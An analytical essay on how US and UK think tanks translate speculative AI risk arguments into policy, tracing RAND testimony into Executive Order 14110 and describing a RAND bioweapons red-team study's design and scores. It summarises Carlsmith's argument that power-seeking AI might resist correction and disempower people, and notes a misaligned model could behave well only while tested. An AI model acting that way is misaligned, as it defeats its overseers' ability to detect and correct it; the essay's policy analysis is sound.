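# How think tanks turn speculative AI risk analysis into policy proposals

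## The institutions and the two kinds of document

Many of the best-known arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) concern systems that did not exist at the time. The arguments are conditional: if developers build machines of a certain kind, and those machines end up pursuing aims that nobody intended, people could lose the ability to correct them or switch them off. A Senate staffer can do little with such an argument without knowing which company has to report what, to which agency, under which law. Since the late 2010s, a handful of think tanks in the United States and Britain have worked to supply these details. Their proposals include reporting thresholds, legal definitions of risky models, safety tests and rules on exporting chips.

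A conceptual risk report argues, mostly from premises rather than experiments, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A policy memo is a short document that tells an official what to do, which legal power to use and why to act now. Written testimony to a legislature and many think-tank briefs do the same, so they count as memos too. Intermediaries are organisations that take research or arguments from elsewhere and recast them for officials. The reports tend to be about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend, and about the loss of control that might follow. The memos more often deal with misuse, in which a person or a state uses AI to do harm, for example in a cyberattack.

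### A risk report and a congressional testimony

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, wrote one of the fullest statements of the worry about misalignment. He worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, the main philanthropic funder of research on AI risk, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. His argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and a deadline of 2070:

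1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power (science, military strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for those plans.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Building such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
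4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone.
6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly a drastic cut in the value of the futures open to humanity.

A claim about incentives connects the premises. Power helps with many objectives, so a system that plans well and has the wrong objective has a reason to acquire power and to resist losing it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to prevent the cleanup.

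Much of the report, which runs to about fifty pages before the references and has 184 footnotes, discusses doubts about its own argument. The section on probabilities opens with reasons to distrust its numbers. He warns that the premises are too imprecise for forecasting in the strict sense, and that people can go wrong when they assign probabilities to each step of a long argument. The whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he mostly discusses it with people who already worry about it. His estimate was roughly 5 per cent, which he raised a year later to more than 10.

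Carlsmith does not ask officials to do anything. He sets aside the question of which interventions might help in his introduction, and in his closing paragraph he calls what to do about the risk "a further question". He treats laws as possible events in his forecast. After a serious AI failure, governments might pass regulations or reach international agreements, and that could be enough to avert the catastrophe.

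On 8 March 2023 Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, testified before the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. His testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny 2023), is three pages long. One sentence names the dangers: novel cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and advanced biological weapons. Four bullet points explain why these are hard for a government to address, for instance because commercial firms drive the technology and often operate outside national security frameworks. Most of the rest lists eight actions for national security organisations, in particular the Department of Homeland Security. Matheny recommends that the department track AI in its cybersecurity planning. He also wants the government to treat the computing hardware used for AI as critical infrastructure "that can be stolen or subverted",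 bring in private-sector experts on short appointments, and spend more on biodefence.

Matheny gives no probabilities and no reasons why he might be mistaken. He hedges only in his choice of verbs. Officials should "consider" a regulatory framework and requirements for tracking chips, but they should "increase" investment in biosecurity. It would be unfair to read this as overconfidence, because a senator has to decide whether to draft a bill or press an agency, and has less time than Carlsmith's readers, who are deciding what to believe. According to a footnote, the testimony is not a research publication, though RAND's witnesses routinely draw on RAND's research.

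Misalignment is almost absent. The seventh action comes closest to addressing it, by having federal purchasers require measures that stop AI systems from "misbehaving due to accidents or adversaries". A system that seeks power against its developers' wishes would presumably fall under "accidents", but a reader unfamiliar with the idea would be unlikely to infer this.

Six months later, Jeff Alstott (2023), a RAND colleague, gave a subcommittee of the same committee another three-page testimony with six actions, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, this time with some numerical thresholds. It says the government should require reports on computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, and that stricter security duties could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It mentions "progressively more general intelligence" once, in a list between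 nuclear weapons and "other threats not yet conceived". It also states, without citation or the pages of qualification a report like Carlsmith's would have included, that existing models can already assist nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics.

Neither RAND witness cites Carlsmith, so although the comparison shows how far apart the two genres are, it can't show that one document drew on the other. Testimony is also not always silent about more speculative systems. In March 2025, RAND's Jim Mitre warned the Senate Armed Services Committee about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks (The Washington Times, 2025). Even then, he described the danger in terms a defence committee would recognise, as a sudden "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a decisive advantage.

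### The intermediaries

RAND is by far the oldest organisation doing this work. According to RAND's *Our History*, the US Army Air Forces created Project RAND in 1946, under contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to retain the civilian scientists who had helped win the war. It became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Its first report also dealt with a technology that did not yet exist. Written to a three-week deadline more than a decade before Sputnik, it set out a design for a "world-circling spaceship". RAND now runs research centres for the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and the US federal government remains its main audience. Much of its AI work sits in its Global and Emerging Risks Division, which Matan Chorev has led since March 2026 (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026). The division houses the Center on AI, Security, and Technology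 (CAST), where RAND lists research on securing AI systems, AI and biology, computing power as a policy tool, and specific legal options. Among RAND's AI publications, *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws recommendations from 26 policy games about severe economic disruption after the arrival of AGI.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in January 2019 in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who later went to the White House and then to RAND. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he explained that demand for analysis of AI policy had grown much faster than supply, and that as an official he had made high-stakes decisions with less data than he wanted. He did not base his case for CSET on catastrophe, and described the AI systems of the day as brittle, easy to fool and nothing like Skynet. CSET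 works from large datasets on publications, patents, investment and workforce, and writes for the White House, the Pentagon and Congress. CSET's *Funding Policy* states that the centre does not advocate for policies, though its publications may assess which actions would promote security. An official reading those publications may find it hard to tell such assessments from advocacy. CSET also trains its own staff for government careers and counts the alumni who have moved into policy posts among its achievements. Helen Toner became interim executive director in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025).

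The political scientist Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018 at the University of Oxford, as a programme of the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. GovAI became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Of these institutions, it is the most like a university department. It publishes long papers on regulating frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) and on computing power as a policy tool for governments, and it runs fellowships for new researchers. Its readers work in the British, American and European Union governments and in the AI companies.

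Researchers from the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in 2023. IAPS writes mostly for the US government, in short reports, memos and responses to agencies' requests for comment. Its specialities include export controls on chips and the security of AI companies.

Angus Mercer founded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London in 2019 under the name Alpenglow. It advises the UK government on AI, biosecurity and how the state manages extreme risks in general. It is useful to academics partly because it knows how Whitehall works. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, recommends that researchers briefing the Cabinet Office keep to a script and team up with a "policy-bridging"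 organisation, such as Alpenglow.

A small circle of people does this work. When Alstott testified at the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) hearing, one of the two other witnesses was Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director.

### How research reaches a decision

The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) reviews several decades of research on how officials use evidence. Most of that research rejects the model in which an official facing a decision lacks a piece of information, reads a report and decides. The American scholar Carol Weiss, the central figure in this field, called the direct application of findings to a decision "instrumental" use. Census results are used this way when they feed almost by formula into the distribution of congressional seats. But Weiss thought it took "an extraordinary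 concatenation of circumstances" for research to move a policy decision directly.

More often, in her view, use is "conceptual". Ideas slowly change how officials define a problem and which options they consider, a process she called enlightenment, which might take five or ten years, or longer. On AI, use would be instrumental if an agency copied a threshold of 10^26 operations from testimony into a rule. It would be conceptual if an official who had seen chips as ordinary merchandise came to think a government should track them, but could not say which document changed their mind. Weiss also described tactical use, where people use research to support or attack an existing proposal, and other scholars add a purely symbolic kind. The National Research Council concedes that the boundaries blur and that officials themselves probably can't say which kind they are engaged in, which is a problem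 for any think tank that claims to have influenced a law.

Weiss drew on her own research. *Evaluation's Impact*, MIT OpenCourseWare's notes from a guest lecture she gave, mentions six of her empirical studies, beginning with a 1970s survey of mental health officials, administrators and researchers. But those officials had completed studies they could use or ignore. A conceptual risk report offers officials premises and a line of reasoning, and its central claims concern machines nobody has yet been able to test. Weiss warned that slow diffusion spreads oversimplified and wrong ideas as readily as good ones, and might deserve the name "endarkenment". That danger seems greater here, since there is less evidence for correcting a distorted version of the argument.

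Policy scholars call an organisation that stands between researchers and officials a knowledge broker. The idea starts from the observation that researchers add complications and put off conclusions, whereas politicians want a plain lesson that leads to action. The National Research Council separates one-way translation, which repackages findings in simpler terms, from brokering, in which a third party carries on a conversation with both sides. It names think tanks as typical brokers, and CSET and RAND fit the description. CSET takes part of its research agenda from questions that policymakers send in. Sella Nevo, who directs CAST, says in RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026) that the centre has a key role in bringing together the technology, national security and policy communities. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the White House before they testified, so each had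 been on both sides of the conversation. The Council found little assessment of whether brokering gets more research used.

### From argument to proposal

An intermediary has to do six things to turn an argument like Carlsmith's into a document like Alstott's. The order can vary, and one author seldom does all six.

1. **Choose a threat.** The memo has to name a harm that some agency already deals with, such as a biological attack.
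2. **Choose a measurable trigger.** Nobody can read a tendency to seek power off a meter. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, and a company can estimate how many operations it used to train a model.
3. **Write a definition or a test.** A rule must specify which systems it covers and how anyone would know that a system has failed. "Strategic awareness" works well enough as a premise, but a lawyer could argue about it for years.
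4. **Find a legal power.** Some agency must have the authority to demand the report or hold back the product, or else Congress must create it. Alstott points to the way the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches.
5. **Express the uncertainty.** The author decides how much of the original doubt to pass on, and whether as a number, a range of scenarios or a cautious verb.
6. **Deliver the result.** This may mean a hearing, a private briefing or a comment on a draft rule. Sometimes the author takes a job in the agency.

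## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

Jeff Alstott's Senate testimony in September 2023 was part of a longer effort that included a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he had circulated five months earlier. Six weeks after the hearing, President Biden signed an executive order that covered many of the same subjects. Politico and a Republican senator later credited RAND with a large part in writing it. RAND accepts that its researchers helped. It is hard to establish from outside how much they helped, but anyone can compare the order with what Alstott asked for.

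### The licensing draft and the hearing

On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. Politico described the email that October in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Alstott wanted Congress to pass licensing requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems, and wrote that about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had already seen the proposal. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email's contents and said Alstott had asked for discretion because the draft was not final.

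The email is therefore solid evidence that Alstott was promoting a licensing scheme to Congress in the spring of 2023. He is the only source for the figure of 40 staffers, and those who saw a draft were not necessarily persuaded by it.

A licence is a much stronger tool than a duty to report. A company that needs a licence can't go ahead until an official approves, whereas a company with a duty to report only has to tell the government what it is doing. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in their framework for an AI law, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman urged Congress to adopt it, and Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee. But Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench them. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy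 replied that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of those companies, also opposed licensing, saying it "looks like picking winners".

When Alstott testified on 19 September, his written recommendations no longer used the word "license" but kept the idea. His third recommendation was that outsiders assess frontier models before, during and after training, and that the government be able to hold back a model until its developer had fixed any problems. At the hearing, according to the transcript published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, he explained his comparison with rocket launches. He said the Federal Aviation Administration approves only launches that point away from people's houses, and that officials should likewise be able to give an AI model "a green light or a red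 light".

Senator Mitt Romney asked who in the government should be in charge of this. Alstott answered that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, with the Department of Transportation covering self-driving cars, for example. But if someone was about to release an AI system that would predictably kill millions of people, he said, no part of the government had clear authority to deal with it, "and so that needs to be created". He said Congress could give the new authority to an independent agency or to the Department of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy.

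Romney told the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations, and that this might be an overstatement. He thought it unreasonable to expect senators to work out the technical stages and draft a bill around them, and said, "It is just not going to happen."

People in the White House had their own reasons to stop waiting for Congress. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, ran Biden's AI strategy. Days after the order, Politico published a profile of him, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* (2023), which traces the shift away from Congress to the end of 2022, when another federal privacy bill failed. After that, technology policy moved towards the White House, which had limited powers but could use them without Congress.

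### What the order required, and under which laws

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register and covers immigration, civil rights and consumer protection as well as security. The parts that resemble Alstott's testimony are all in section 4.

Section 4 turns on a new legal term, the "dual-use foundation model". This means a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. Companies that were developing such a model, or showed an intention to, had to keep the government informed about three things:

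- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let whoever has them run it), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

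The order left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define which models the reporting requirement covered. Until then, it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number that Alstott had given in his written testimony. The order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences does not appear in that testimony. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and computing power.

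Biden needed an existing statute to impose duties on private companies without a new act of Congress, and for these reports he chose the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry towards national defence. It is best known for letting the government make manufacturers fill its orders first, but officials also use it to demand information from companies about what they can produce. In keeping with that use, the order says the reports are meant "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". This treats safe AI as something the country needs a steady supply of, so the secretary responsible for that supply may demand information from the companies that provide it.

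This was faster, since the Commerce Department could start within 90 days, but it limited what the drafters could plausibly ask for. Surveying AI developers is fairly similar to surveying defence manufacturers, while forbidding a company to release a product until the government has approved it is a much bigger change. The drafters didn't attempt that, and nothing in section 4 gives Commerce the power to stop a training run or a release, however alarming a report might be.

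Section 4 relied on two other sources of power. For cloud companies, the order used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. It built on an emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015, so the resulting rules could cover a cloud company's foreign customers but not its American ones. For gene synthesis, the business of making custom genetic material, the order relied on the government's ability to attach conditions to its research grants.

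### RAND's part in the drafting

On 15 December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in the order. The report drew on a recording of an internal RAND meeting and on an unnamed researcher. In a later letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that Matheny had said, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Citing Politico, Cruz also wrote that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and other staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4.

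RAND has given several accounts of its role. A spokesperson said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions, a description Cruz calls an attempt to minimise its contribution. Sella Nevo, who then directed a small RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technologies, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that Politico had written in a "conspiratorial tone" about something ordinary, since RAND had supplied policymakers with analysis for decades. He said that neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or had known about it, though their work might have indirectly influenced some of its non-security parts. In September 2025 a RAND spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND researchers had given policymakers technical expertise and analysis when asked (Fox News, *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against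 Trump's AI*, 2025).

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The head of a large institute can tell his staff that it helped with an order without having worked on the order himself. RAND's own statements establish that its researchers contributed at officials' request. The scale of their contribution remains in dispute, and "technical expertise and analysis" could mean anything from a phone call to several pages of legal text. The claim about substantial drafts depends on Politico's reporting. Without seeing the drafts, outsiders can't tell whether the White House adopted, cut or rewrote them.

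Cruz, then the most senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024. He presented the order as part of a Biden administration plan to control speech. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) lists his five demands for information. The first was for a detailed explanation of RAND's role in drafting the order. Cruz also wanted the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised anyone in the federal government about it. He gave Matheny two weeks to respond.

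Besides citing Politico, Cruz made his own argument that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" that Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress. Parts of his letter are inaccurate. He describes section 4 as letting officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model", but by Alstott's estimate, the interim threshold for most models was several times higher than any system built by then had reached. His claim about the six recommendations, however, doesn't depend on leaks or unnamed sources, because the order and the recommendations are both public.

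### The six recommendations beside the order

| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 of the order contains | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of large computing clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) report them, secure them and check the identity of customers who run very large computations | Owners must report clusters that can exceed 10^20 operations per second. Commerce must propose rules under which US cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models | The duty to report stays. Customer checks cover foreigners only. The duty to secure clusters is gone |
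| Make developers protect models trained with over 10^26 operations from theft and leaks | Developers must report who holds the weights and how they protect them | A duty to protect becomes a duty to report |
| Have outsiders assess frontier models before, during and after training, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | Developers must report red-team results and the safety measures they have taken | A duty to report replaces outside assessment. Nobody can hold a model back |
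| Create a safe harbour where companies and the government can share safety and security problems | No equivalent | Missing |
| Make sellers of gene synthesis services and devices check who their customers are | A framework to encourage screening, including customer screening. Agencies that fund life-science research must make recipients buy from suppliers that follow it | A requirement becomes encouragement, plus a condition on federal money |
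| Make suppliers screen genetic material above a certain length (for example, 50 base pairs) for its potential to cause disease | The same framework, with criteria for identifying dangerous sequences but no minimum length | As in the row above |

The order matches Alstott's proposals most closely on computing clusters, but even there the numbers differ. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, could perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. A cluster would have needed tens of thousands of H100s to reach the order's threshold, several times as many as the 10,000 chips in Alstott's example. The order's customer checks were narrower than Alstott's because they relied on emergency powers. He wanted checks on "anyone doing a very large computation", which would have included an American start-up renting chips from an American cloud company.

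Alstott had asked for a rule against weak security, but the order only required developers to describe the security they had. A developer that guarded its model weights badly could comply by reporting this accurately. The reports still had some value, since officials who know about a weakness can warn the company or ask Congress for more power.

The order weakened his third recommendation the most. He wanted someone other than the developer to judge, at several points in a model's development, whether it threatened national security, with consequences if it did. Under the order, developers reported on their own models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming within 270 days. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had conducted on a list of dangers, so a company that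 had run none would have had little to report. The list included biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

The order did prepare for stronger regulation. It directed the Department of Energy to build tools for testing models for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, among others. It also gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to send the president a report on how AI might help people make weapons of these kinds. The report was to recommend ways to regulate the training, release and use of the models involved, so licensing became one topic in a commissioned study.

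The fourth recommendation, a safe harbour, has no counterpart in section 4. A safe harbour protects people who disclose a problem from some of the legal consequences. Companies that discover a dangerous flaw may hesitate to tell their rivals or the government, because the admission could help someone sue them and because close cooperation between competitors can break antitrust law. Protection from lawsuits normally takes an act of Congress, which may be why the drafters left it out. Companies therefore had to disclose more to the government without the protection Alstott had wanted.

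The order's approach to gene synthesis shows how a government can use research funding to get some of the effect of a rule without imposing one. The order told the White House science office to design a framework that would "encourage" suppliers to screen their orders and customers. Suppliers could ignore the framework, but agencies that funded life-science research then had to require their grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. This gave suppliers who wanted university customers a commercial reason to comply. Buyers with private money could still go elsewhere, and a terrorist group is more likely than a federally funded laboratory to be such a buyer. The order went further than Alstott in one respect, by having the Department of Homeland Security stress-test the screening systems and report on them every year.

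If "captures" means that the order addresses the same subjects, Cruz's claim is correct for five recommendations but not for the safe harbour. If it means that the order imposed what Alstott proposed, the claim is correct for only part of the first recommendation. This also undermines the rest of his letter. He accuses the administration of "an audacious plan for the government to control AI development", but of Alstott's recommendations, the order most weakened the one that would have given officials that control.

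### Other hands in the text

Even a perfect match between RAND's proposals and the order would not have shown that RAND wrote it. Officials, companies, funders and other think tanks were discussing the same few ideas in 2023, and several of these groups had more direct ways to influence the text than RAND did.

Reed's own office was the most obvious other influence on the order. According to Politico's profile, he led the order's creation. He chaired AI meetings that were scheduled three times a week and regularly attended by the national security adviser and the director of the National Economic Council. In the summer, Biden asked his cabinet to study several AI questions, including how to classify the power of new models, which a threshold based on computing power tries to do. Reed worried more about fraud and faked voices than about pandemics. He said the White House did worry about home-made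 biological weapons, but "we're just as worried about what scammers can do". His priorities help explain why the order is so broad. The reporting duties and the rules for cloud companies take up about two of its 36 pages, so RAND's researchers could have greatly influenced those pages while having very little influence on the whole order.

AI companies also helped shape the order. In May 2023 the White House summoned the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic and gave them a month to propose ideas for rules. Reed's office worked with the companies on a document, and in July the White House announced a set of voluntary commitments, including one to let third parties test models before release. Nevo pointed out to VentureBeat that the commitments already covered securing model weights. They came months before he and his RAND colleagues published their report on the subject, which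 is a good reason not to credit that report with the idea. But the commitments don't explain how a voluntary promise became a compulsory reporting requirement with a numerical threshold, and RAND may well have influenced that step.

Some of the ideas were in print before Alstott sent his email. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, published twelve tentative ideas for American AI policy. They included tracking advanced chips, licensing large clusters and frontier models, requiring information security and testing, and creating a narrow antitrust safe harbour for companies that work together on safety. Each of Alstott's first four recommendations closely resembles an item on that list. Alstott may have taken them from Muehlhauser, Muehlhauser may have drawn on conversations with people like Alstott, or both may have written down what their circle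 already believed. Others also supported gene synthesis screening. At the September hearing, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called for research into how synthesis companies could recognise dangerous sequences that are on no official list, and CSET's Dewey Murdick mentioned DNA screening as a priority.

Policy ideas can reach government through the people it hires as well as through documents. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while working in Biden's White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help shape the administration's AI policies. Alstott also worked in the White House. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner does not connect him with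 any particular clause of the order. But an administration that had employed all three men might have arrived at similar proposals even if RAND had sent it no emails.

The order could also resemble Alstott's testimony because the government's plans influenced what he said. RAND says its researchers helped because policymakers asked them to. If those requests came before 19 September, Alstott knew something about the government's plans when he testified, and some of his recommendations may have reflected drafts that officials were already discussing.

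The best textual evidence for a direct link is that the testimony and the order share the threshold of 10^26. Many people in 2023 thought the government should monitor the largest models, but fewer would have drawn the line in the same place. Still, 10^26 is a round number just above the largest systems of the time, so two drafters could have chosen it independently, and the match does not show who chose it first. The order also contains technical details that the testimony lacks, such as the biological threshold and a minimum network speed for clusters. These might have come from government engineers or from the RAND drafts that Politico described.

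RAND researchers probably influenced the wording of section 4, since RAND admits to contributing and Politico's source describes written drafts. Nobody can tell from the public texts which sentences they wrote, or whether the order would have looked much different without them. Dated drafts, with the names of the people who edited them, would resolve much of this uncertainty, and full answers to Cruz's first two demands might too.

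### What the reporting duty produced

The reporting duty took effect on time. At the end of January 2024, the White House announced that agencies had met all of the order's 90-day deadlines. *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (Government Executive, 2024) reported that the administration was using the Defense Production Act to make developers give the Commerce Department "vital information" about their systems, namely safety test results.

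This is the administration's own account of meeting its deadlines, and it shows only that the legal process worked. The reports went to the department, not the public, so outsiders could not judge whether they were candid or whether any official acted on them. There may also have been few reports. When Alstott recommended a threshold of 10^26 operations, he described it as several times larger than any previous AI system, so in the first months the duty probably applied more to companies' plans than to finished models. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but it had not issued a final version when the order ended.

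RAND researchers Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra, whom Cruz quotes in his letter, warned in April 2024 that the order "could be overturned by a new president" and suggested that Congress consider more permanent legislation. Congress passed no such law. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. It was the fifty-ninth of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In the opening paragraph, the White House justifies the revocations by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and doesn't mention AI.

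The revocation removed the president's instruction to collect reports, but it did not automatically cancel what agencies had already done. A second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), followed within days. It told senior officials to review every action taken under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The national emergency over foreign hacking, which Biden's order had used as the legal basis for its rules on cloud companies, stayed in force. Trump confirmed this to Congress in March 2025, so a later president could have used the same legal basis again. In June 2026 Trump issued an order on AI security, as Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

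## Replacing extinction with threats governments already handle

In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked companies to pause their largest AI experiments, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?*. Governments have agencies, budgets and laws for pandemics and nuclear war, but as Alstott told Senator Romney that September, no part of the US government had clear authority over an AI system about to kill millions of people. Authors who want officials to act therefore tend to start with a danger those officials already handle and describe AI as making it worse.

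In March 2023, Matheny replaced extinction with threats the government already handled. The Department of Homeland Security had a cybersecurity strategy and teams that stage mock attacks, so he could ask it to include AI in both. The government already funded biodefence, so he could ask it to spend more. He could not point to a comparable programme for AI systems that misbehave by themselves.

Alstott came a little closer to discussing misalignment. He told senators that models already on the market still showed "unsafe and unanticipated behaviors", and that the science of explaining why was in its infancy. But he did not say what such behaviour might lead to in a more capable system. He next listed weapons, then spent a full paragraph on pandemics, warning that a lone attacker might eventually be able to kill millions.

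One American law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, does require officials to assess risks on the scale of extinction. To help the Federal Emergency Management Agency respond to the act, RAND (2024) used Department of Homeland Security funding to assess AI together with asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and severe pandemics. But an agency required to assess a risk can't necessarily order a company to reduce it, and emergency managers have little to do with how companies train models.

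Think tanks still replace extinction with threats governments already handle. The Federation of American Scientists spent 18 months on AI and existential risk with the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 open letter. The project divided the subject into nuclear weapons, biosecurity, cyber operations and military uses of AI. Its organisers concluded that AI changes the speed and scale of existing risks and adds new ones. They may well be right, and an author can sincerely worry about both bioterrorists and misaligned machines. But readers who are told only about bioterrorists will support different policies from readers who are told about both.

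### A danger with a human attacker

Somebody who wants to use AI to make a biological weapon needs access to a capable model, and later needs genetic material, equipment and a place to work. To get each of these, they deal with a company that can ask who they are or refuse to serve them. Alstott could therefore recommend identity checks on customers who rent computing power and screening of orders for synthetic genes.

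RAND researcher Steph Guerra wants to restrict access to the biological datasets most open to misuse, mostly to legitimate scientists, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Another RAND report lists nine ways to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

These measures do little about the danger Carlsmith described. If a hospital rents a misaligned model, an identity check verifies the customer but doesn't detect the misalignment. Securing the model weights prevents theft, but the developer who built the faulty system still has them. Misalignment is also harder to test for than misuse. A tester can check whether a model would help a terrorist by asking it for help, but a model with aims of its own might behave well for as long as it is being tested. Carlsmith's third premise is that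 such systems could still look attractive to deploy.

Some measures help against both dangers. An AI system trying to make a pathogen would have to order materials from somebody, so gene synthesis screening could obstruct it as it would a human buyer. Alstott's proposal to let officials hold back an unsafe model would also work whatever made the model unsafe, including misalignment. The executive order weakened this proposal the most.

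The choice of threat also affects who opposes the policy. Companies can accept a story about misuse much more easily than one about misalignment, because it presents the developer as a potential victim of theft and the government's natural partner rather than as the source of the danger. Officials who depend on the companies for information also have a reason to prefer the misuse story.

However, attackers can be hard to find. A biology student, for example, may ask a chatbot the same question as a terrorist. Matheny warned the Senate that AI lacks the telltale signs that intelligence agencies use to distinguish harmful from harmless activity, or deliberate misuse from an accident.

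Shifting the focus to biological weapons also gave the think tanks a claim that researchers could test. Nobody in 2023 could run an experiment on whether a future system would disempower humanity, but researchers could study misuse by giving some people a chatbot and others only the internet, then comparing the results.

### RAND's red-team study

Alstott claimed that existing models could already assist the "conception, design, and implementation" of biological attacks. RAND was studying part of this claim at about the time of the hearing. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) tested whether large language models (the systems behind chatbots) as of summer 2023 made it easier to plan such an attack.

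The researchers formed twelve teams of three people and asked each to write a plan as a group of attackers in one of four scenarios: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, or a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had a model called LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. The researchers assigned the teams at random. Most teams were meant to combine a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work at most 80 hours. They could not use classified information, printed sources or the dark web.

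Eight experts then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four judging the biology and four the security side. After giving provisional scores, they met for two days, heard the lowest and highest scorers explain their reasoning, and scored again. Each plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), so that a plan that was strong on one side and hopeless on the other would still score badly.

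| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

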